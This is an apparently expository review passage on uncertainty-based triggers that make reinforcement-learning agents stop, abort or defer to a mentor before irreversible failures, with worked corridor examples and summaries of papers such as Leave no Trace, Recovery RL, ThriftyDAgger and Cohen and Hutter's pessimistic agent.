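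Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat unfamiliar situations as failures, without adding up their uncertainty. Their system gives each situation a safety margin, m(s), which is negative if the situation is a known failure or the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. It then learns a safety value:

S(s) = (1 − γ)m(s) + γ min{m(s), max_a S(s′)}

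The minimum carries the worst margin along the path back to earlier states, so a long safe stretch can't make up for one failure. The maximum means the value applies to an agent that takes the safest available action from then on. A separate filter switches the agent from its usual policy to a backup policy when the predicted next state has a safety value near or below zero.

Suppose the margin is 1 in the corridor and −1 in the room. With the door and γ = 0.99, the safety value just behind the door is −0.85, so the backup policy takes over at step 11. Without the door, the agent can always turn back, and the backup policy doesn't take over until step 19. Like Joshi and colleagues' rule, the filter responds to the door. But at γ = 0.9, the safety value just behind the door is +0.14, so the filter lets the agent through. The minimum removes the averaging along the path, but discounting can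 still make the filter miss a distant failure.

The equation doesn't fully address the point about rare branches either. It uses next states drawn from a learned model, and if a network learns the average result of those draws, a 1% branch still has only a 1% weight. Using the worst possible next state instead of the average would fix this. But an agent that treated every conceivable transition as equally important could hardly move, so someone has to decide which possibilities are too unlikely to count.

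A reactive trigger handles rare branches well if the agent can still stop safely after the branch. In 99 runs out of 100, the agent passes the junction without interruption, and in the remaining run it calls for help when it enters the room. If stopping is no longer safe after the junction, the operator has to choose between interrupting many harmless runs and accepting an occasional disaster.

### When every next state looks equally good

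Zhou and colleagues' local uncertainty w is zero when all the next states have the same mean value. For example, if an action could lead to any of five rooms with the same mean value, w is zero even if the agent knows nothing about which room it will reach.

This is correct for the posterior variance, because learning which room comes next wouldn't change the agent's estimate. Uncertainty about what is inside the rooms still reaches earlier states through the recursion.

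The predicted values may be equal only because the value network has never received a reward and predicts zero for all five rooms. If the network that predicts U has no data there either, it may also predict zero, and then no uncertainty reaches the earlier states. Luis and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their pendulum experiments. The original local uncertainty, ν, doesn't depend on the predicted values, so it avoids this problem, but it would trigger far too many alarms at a high discount factor.

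Seo and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring disagreement about the transition. They train several networks to predict the next state and calculate how much the predictions differ, after subtracting the randomness that each network predicts. They apply this to the current state and action, because a predicted state can look familiar even when the prediction is wrong. In one of their examples, a simulated car drives into a region missing from the training data, and the model predicts that it reappears somewhere safe. A novelty score for the predicted state would be low, but the networks can still disagree strongly about the transition.

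The threshold is set so that familiar transitions fall below it with a chosen probability. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the system will catch unfamiliar transitions, since there are no examples of them to test on. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a run. If each familiar step has an independent 1% chance of triggering the rule, about 63% of 100-step runs will include at least one needless stop.

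### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent can also be cautious without estimating a variance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised Bayesian agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior probability. It adds them to a set, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected value across that set is highest.

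At each step, the agent may hand the choice of action to a mentor, who could be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates X, the value of following that mentor in that world. If Y is the worst-case value of its own best plan, it defers when

X > Y + Z

where Z is positive random noise. It also defers if Y is zero, the lowest possible value.

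Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the room is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1, and turning back is always worth 0.5. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps both models. Entering has a worst-case value of 0.1, so the agent plans to turn back, and Y is 0.5. If the agent is sure that the mentor would enter, X is 0.9 half the time and 0.1 otherwise. With Z drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent defers 10% of the time and otherwise turns back.

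Unlike in the earlier rules, the agent here asks for help mainly when the mentor might do better than the agent's already cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. These results assume that the agent's set of models includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. Nobody has to specify the event, as long as it belongs to a broad class that the agent's models can represent. For any such event, there is a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Past data can't count against this model, because its predictions have been the same as the true model's. If β is high enough,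 the model stays in the agent's set and assigns the event the lowest possible value. In the corridor, entering the room is such an event, so an agent that plans with these models has a reason to turn back before the door, even though it has passed the door thousands of times.

The required β can be very close to 1. The proof bounds the chance of failure by (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the pessimistic model. If that probability is 0.00001, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. Starting with a long period of actions chosen by the mentor could make this requirement less extreme. If a harmless model had 98% probability and a model in which the room is a disaster had the other 2%, an agent with a more ordinary β of 0.95 would drop the disaster model.

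This agent responds only to bad surprises, so it avoids the first problem with variance. It still weights known rare branches by their probability within each model, because it minimises an expected value. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the method is tractable only with very simple sets of models, and their performance results cover how the agent eventually performs but not how soon it gets there.

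### How a reactive trigger can prevent irreversible errors

Asking for help in unfamiliar situations is sometimes enough even when errors are irreversible. However, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove a limit that applies to every rule for asking, including anticipatory ones. Their agent faces a long series of situations and can ask a mentor for the right action. In the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the fraction of steps at which it asks falls to zero.

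The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes the right action in each one independent of the others. For example, if an agent faces 10,000 sections over a million steps and can ask its mentor only 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If the largest possible risk of catastrophe from any wrong action is 1 in 20,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 80,000, while the mentor would certainly avoid it.

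The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a family that is simple enough to learn, and the mentor's action in one situation is also fairly safe in similar ones. The agent can then follow what it has learned and ask the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from those it has already asked about. As the number of steps grows, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks go to zero.

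*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to collect reward in an environment they can't reset. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who makes a separate run from the same starting state. If we instead judged the agent in the corridor only by how well it behaved in the situations it reached, walking through the door would carry no penalty, because no action could help afterwards.

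Their trigger is reactive, but it measures familiarity differently from a visit count. A state is familiar only if it is close to one where the mentor chose the action that the agent now proposes. Thousands of unsupervised walks along the corridor would not make it familiar. The agent would ask on the first step and, if necessary, again near the door, where a mentor who knew about the room could tell it to turn back. The mentor considers the later consequences when answering, so the agent doesn't need to estimate them.

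A one-way door is hard to reconcile with the assumption that similar states call for similar actions. If the mentor walks forward at step 10 and turns back at step 11, the right actions differ in two places that may look almost the same. An agent that treated these states as close together could copy the mentor's action from step 10 and walk through the door. The theory requires a distance measure that separates such states. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

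The number of questions can also be large. Over T steps, it grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of values that describe a state. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n = 1, and 530,000 when n = 10. The mentor has to answer each one before the agent acts. If an answer would arrive too late and the agent can't wait, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent would have to ask before it reached the unfamiliar state.

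## What do experiments on rejecting tasks, aborting and asking for help show?

So far, the case for stopping early rests on worked examples and proofs, and few experiments test it directly. The closest test comes from Zanger and colleagues, who let an agent turn down tasks only before its first step. This resembles the start of the corridor, because the agent's surroundings are familiar then and the trouble comes later.

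### Choosing which doors to avoid

The environment, GoToDoor, is a grid with four doors of different colours in its walls. The agent has to open the door of a given colour. An episode lasts 50 steps. Each time the agent opens the right door, it receives a reward of 1 and starts again from a random position, so a return of 10 means it opened the right door ten times.

The agents learned offline from the records of another agent. That agent used a policy it was learning for the task when the target door was on the south or west wall, but was deliberately given a fixed network with random weights to choose its actions when the door was on the north or east wall. The records therefore include most combinations of grids and colours, but little useful behaviour for the north and east walls. An agent that tries to do better there has to take actions that are rare in the data, and it can't be sure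 where they lead.

At the start of each episode, the agent had to reject four of six colours and then attempted one of the other two. If each wall has one door, a perfect agent would reject the colours on the north and east walls and the two colours that aren't in the grid. One agent rejected tasks at random. The others rejected the four tasks with the highest uncertainty about the action they would take first. The table shows average returns for the smallest and largest grids.

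| How the agent chose tasks to reject | Grid size 5 | Grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with a prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 value functions | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 35 value functions | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Universal value-function uncertainties (UVU) | 10.54 | 6.72 |

UVU trains one network by TD learning to recover a fixed random value function. UVU and the larger ensemble each scored roughly twice as high as random rejection. Their 90% confidence intervals overlap at both grid sizes, so the experiment doesn't show that either is better.

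UVU used 512 outputs, which in the idealised theory makes it as precise as an ensemble of 513 value functions. Three value functions were clearly too few, but 35 did about as well as UVU, so precision beyond that seems to matter little for choosing among six tasks.

### A look-ahead that did worse than guessing

Random network distillation without a prior scored less than random rejection. In the paper's appendix, Zanger and colleagues describe the usual adaptation of random network distillation, which trains a value function on the novelty errors, and show that without a prior it gives poor estimates for untried actions. The plain version in the table is almost certainly this value function with no prior, so its low score is probably due to the missing prior and is not evidence that one-step novelty fails here while value uncertainty succeeds.

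If so, both versions look ahead and differ only in whether the agent adds the current novelty error to the learned output. Unlike the earlier exploration experiments, this comparison therefore isolates the prior's contribution. The prior more than doubled the return, from 3.94 to 10.41 in the smallest grids and from 2.25 to 5.64 in the largest.

Even with the prior, random network distillation fell further behind UVU as the grids grew, from about 1% at size 5 to 16% at size 10. This may be because the prior covers only the first untried step, and larger grids have more steps to cover.

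It is less clear why the plain version did worse than chance. One possible reason is that small novelty errors add up over every step of a policy that stays within the data. If the policy leaves the data, the sum ends with the output of an untrained part of the network, which may be close to zero. Well-covered tasks could then have higher totals, so the agent would reject them.

The comparison therefore shows an extrapolation failure, and the table doesn't include a one-step score. Zanger and colleagues argue that such a score can't be enough, because most combinations of grid and colour appear in the data. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. A one-step score that includes the action might have detected some of the bad tasks, since the random network tends to output the same action each time it is in a given state, so the other actions are rarely tried there.

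### What a ranking leaves open

An agent that always rejects four of six tasks only has to rank them correctly by uncertainty, so multiplying every uncertainty by 100 would not change which ones it rejects. This setup suits UVU, whose scores have no natural scale, but an operator with a stopping rule also has to know when to reject all the tasks or none of them.

The agent decided only once, at the start, so the experiment doesn't show anything about when to stop during a run. The agent also didn't have to look far ahead. The best agents opened a door about every five steps in the smallest grids and every seven or eight in the largest, far fewer than the 20 steps of the corridor. The discount factor was 0.9, at which an agent at the start of the corridor would barely have taken the room into account.

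All the results come from researchers testing their own method on one family of grid worlds. They tuned the settings on the size-10 grids and reported the best policy each method reached during training.

The comparison leaves out a simple competitor that needs no measure of uncertainty, an agent that rejects the tasks with the lowest estimated value. This agent might do well because the records contain few rewards for doors on the north and east walls, or badly because offline agents often overestimate the values of untried actions. Like it, three older sets of experiments on stopping during an episode rely mainly on predicting failure.

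### Aborting before there is no way back

A robot that practises a task usually needs a person to put everything back after each attempt. To reduce this work, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies, one for the task and a reset policy that returns the agent to its starting position. Before each task action, the agent checks that action's value under the reset policy. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability that the agent can return, ignoring discounting. When the value falls below a threshold, the agent aborts the attempt and the reset policy takes over.

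TD learning passes this value back from later states, so the agent can abort before it takes an irreversible step. The signal is predicted failure, and epistemic uncertainty affects it only through an ensemble, usually of 20 value functions. In the standard version, the agent aborts if any of their estimates falls below the threshold.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to learn the task. In a simulation of a robot arm pushing a puck, the agent learned a little more slowly than an ordinary agent but eventually earned the same reward with half the manual resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and earned more reward, probably because it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff. These results are medians over only the random seeds that solved the task,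 which could make a method that sometimes fails look better than it is. In most experiments, however, all five seeds succeeded.

The ensemble was important on the puck task, where an agent with a single value function failed to learn, but this doesn't show that disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried aborting when the mean value fell below the threshold, or only when every value function did. The choice of rule made little difference on the continuous control tasks. It should have mattered if disagreement were causing many of the aborts, because the rules differ most when the value functions disagree. The researchers suggest that the ensemble helped mainly by making predictions less biased in unfamiliar states.

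In the grid world, the choice did matter, and the more cautious agents did worse. Only the agent that waited for every value function to fall below the threshold explored efficiently. The other two never solved the task when the threshold was high.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The method therefore reduces repeated accidents more than first ones.

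### Learning from recorded failures

One way round this is to give the agent examples of failure before it starts. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used recordings that included deliberate mistakes, such as steering towards the nearest obstacle. From these the agent learns the discounted probability of a future failure, F, by TD learning:

F(s,a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[F(s′,a′)]

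Here c is 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 otherwise. If the task policy proposes an action for which F exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy chooses the action instead. F measures only predicted failure, not a lack of data.

The method did better than five earlier safe-learning methods on six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. The researchers report that it traded off the number of successes against the number of failures 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it was 3 times more efficient, based on three runs per method.

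Four of the five earlier methods used the same learned failure probability, mostly as a penalty or constraint while training a single policy. The result is therefore good evidence that a warning works better as a trigger for handing over control than as a penalty, but it doesn't show which warning is best.

The agent did much worse without advance training on the recordings, whereas switching off further learning during the task had a smaller effect. On a task where a robot had to pull out one block without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough, but performance dropped sharply with fewer.

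In most tasks, when a failure occurred, the warning had already put the recovery policy in control, but the policy couldn't prevent the failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the same trigger could be used to call a person. Whether a person could have helped depends on how early the warning came.

### Novelty and predicted failure together

Both of the previous methods depend on predictions that may be wrong in unfamiliar states. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, added a novelty trigger to cover those states. Their robot learns by imitating a human supervisor and has to decide when to hand over control. It does so if either of two numbers is too high:

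- Novelty is the disagreement among several policies about what to do in the current state, after each has trained on a different resample of the supervisor's data. This is a one-step measure of epistemic uncertainty.
- Risk is 1 minus the discounted probability that the robot will complete its task, which it learns by TD learning. This is predicted failure, and it covers later steps.

The researchers argue that novelty alone misses familiar but delicate moments, such as bringing a fork close to somebody's mouth. Risk alone isn't enough either, because the robot's risk estimates are reliable only near its training data. An unfamiliar state triggers a handover anyway, so the risk estimate affects the decision only in familiar states.

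Discounting can make a distant goal look dangerous under this measure of risk. A robot that is certain to succeed in 20 steps has a risk of 0.18 at γ = 0.99 and 0.88 at γ = 0.9.

Hoque and colleagues let the operator state how often the robot may ask for help, and the algorithm then sets each threshold from the states the robot has already visited, so nobody has to choose thresholds by hand. For a budget of 1%, it uses the 99th percentile of past novelty and the 99th percentile of past risk. Between 1% and 2% of the visited states would have exceeded at least one threshold. Because the thresholds are percentiles, the units of the two measures don't matter, and the thresholds adjust when someone changes the discount factor. The drawback is that a robot that is rarely in trouble asks about as often as one that is always in trouble.

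The researchers also define the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the expected number of handovers, L is the time lost in switching and I is the number of steps the supervisor controls each time. With ten handovers, a delay of 5 steps and 20 steps of control, the burden is 250 steps. If switching takes much longer than the help itself, nearly all the burden comes from the number of calls, and a needless early call takes up almost as much time as a useful one.

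In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots performed 80% better and the people 58% better than with the next best algorithm, with less burden on the supervisor. When the trained robot could still ask for help, it always succeeded at inserting a simulated peg and routing a physical cable. These comparisons are between complete algorithms, so they don't show how much of the gain came from novelty and how much from risk.

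### Three rooms behind a one-way door

The table compares these signals in the corridor for three rooms that differ in what the agent knows about them. The first is unexplored. The agent has been in the other two many times, always succeeding in the second and failing half the time in the third. In each case, the agent's goal is inside the room, the door never opens from the inside, and the novelty data cover the same states as the agent's own data. We also assume that each learned estimate is a lookup table that starts at zero and that the operator has chosen sensible thresholds. We inferred the entries from how the methods work, and they are not published results.

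| Signal | Unexplored room | Always succeeds | Fails half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of getting back (Eysenbach and colleagues) | Stops before the door | Stops before the door | Stops before the door |
| Probability of failure (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop | Stops before the door |
| Risk, or 1 minus probability of success (Hoque and colleagues) | Stops before the door | Doesn't stop | Stops before the door |
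| One-step novelty (Hoque and colleagues) | Stops in the room | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop |
| Posterior variance of the value | Stops before the door | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop |

The second and third rows differ for the unexplored room only because of the starting value. Both estimates start at zero and stay there because the agent has no recorded failures or successes in that room. It therefore walks in when it estimates the probability of failure, and stops when it estimates the probability of success. In a neural network, either estimate could drift to any value in the unexplored room, which is the problem the prior addressed in GoToDoor.

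Uncertainty about the value is low for the room that fails half the time, because the agent already knows the odds. Calling for help there can still make sense if the person is better at the task than the agent. Using posterior variance alone to trigger calls would miss this room, and using the probability of failure alone would miss the unexplored room.

### Recent work on asking for help

Most of the recent work on asking for help found in a brief search uses the agent's uncertainty about its current situation. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most recent methods for transferring knowledge between agents use epistemic uncertainty to decide when an agent needs guidance. It describes estimates such as visit counts and ensembles, and notes that counting states without their actions can mislead when rewards are rare or actions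 are continuous.

*When to ASK* (2026) describes an agent that asks a language model for help. At each step, the agent estimates its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs its network several times with different parts switched off at random. It adds the epistemic and aleatoric parts together, and if the total is above a threshold, the language model's suggestion replaces the agent's action. The trigger is reactive because it depends on the current observation. Since the total includes aleatoric uncertainty, the agent could keep asking in a state it knows well, as with the action whose reward is either 100 or nothing. This may be worthwhile if the language model can resolve an ambiguity that more experience would not.

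In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a simulated driver has separate thresholds for the two kinds of uncertainty and asks an expert when either is exceeded. A junction with a blocked view can justify a request even if the driver has been through many like it. After asking, the driver follows the expert for several steps. The paper argues that fixed thresholds are impractical, because nobody knows in advance how large the uncertainties will be and they change as the policy improves. If a threshold is too high, the driver misses useful advice early in training, and if it is too low, the driver comes to depend on the expert.

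*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) is closer to Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. Its Bayesian agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its epistemic uncertainty indicates that pursuing reward is risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall relative to the best mentor goes to zero over time. It also proves that the agent's own reward-seeking policy won't cause any given event of a sufficiently simple kind before a mentor has. The results are theoretical, and the paper doesn't provide a version that a computer could run, which it leaves to future work.

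The search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares a one-step trigger for asking for help with a propagated one, but it was too limited to rule one out. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to set up in a world like the corridor, with and without the one-way door. Hoque and colleagues' percentile method could give both triggers the same number of calls for help, so a difference in results would reflect when each agent asked, not how often.
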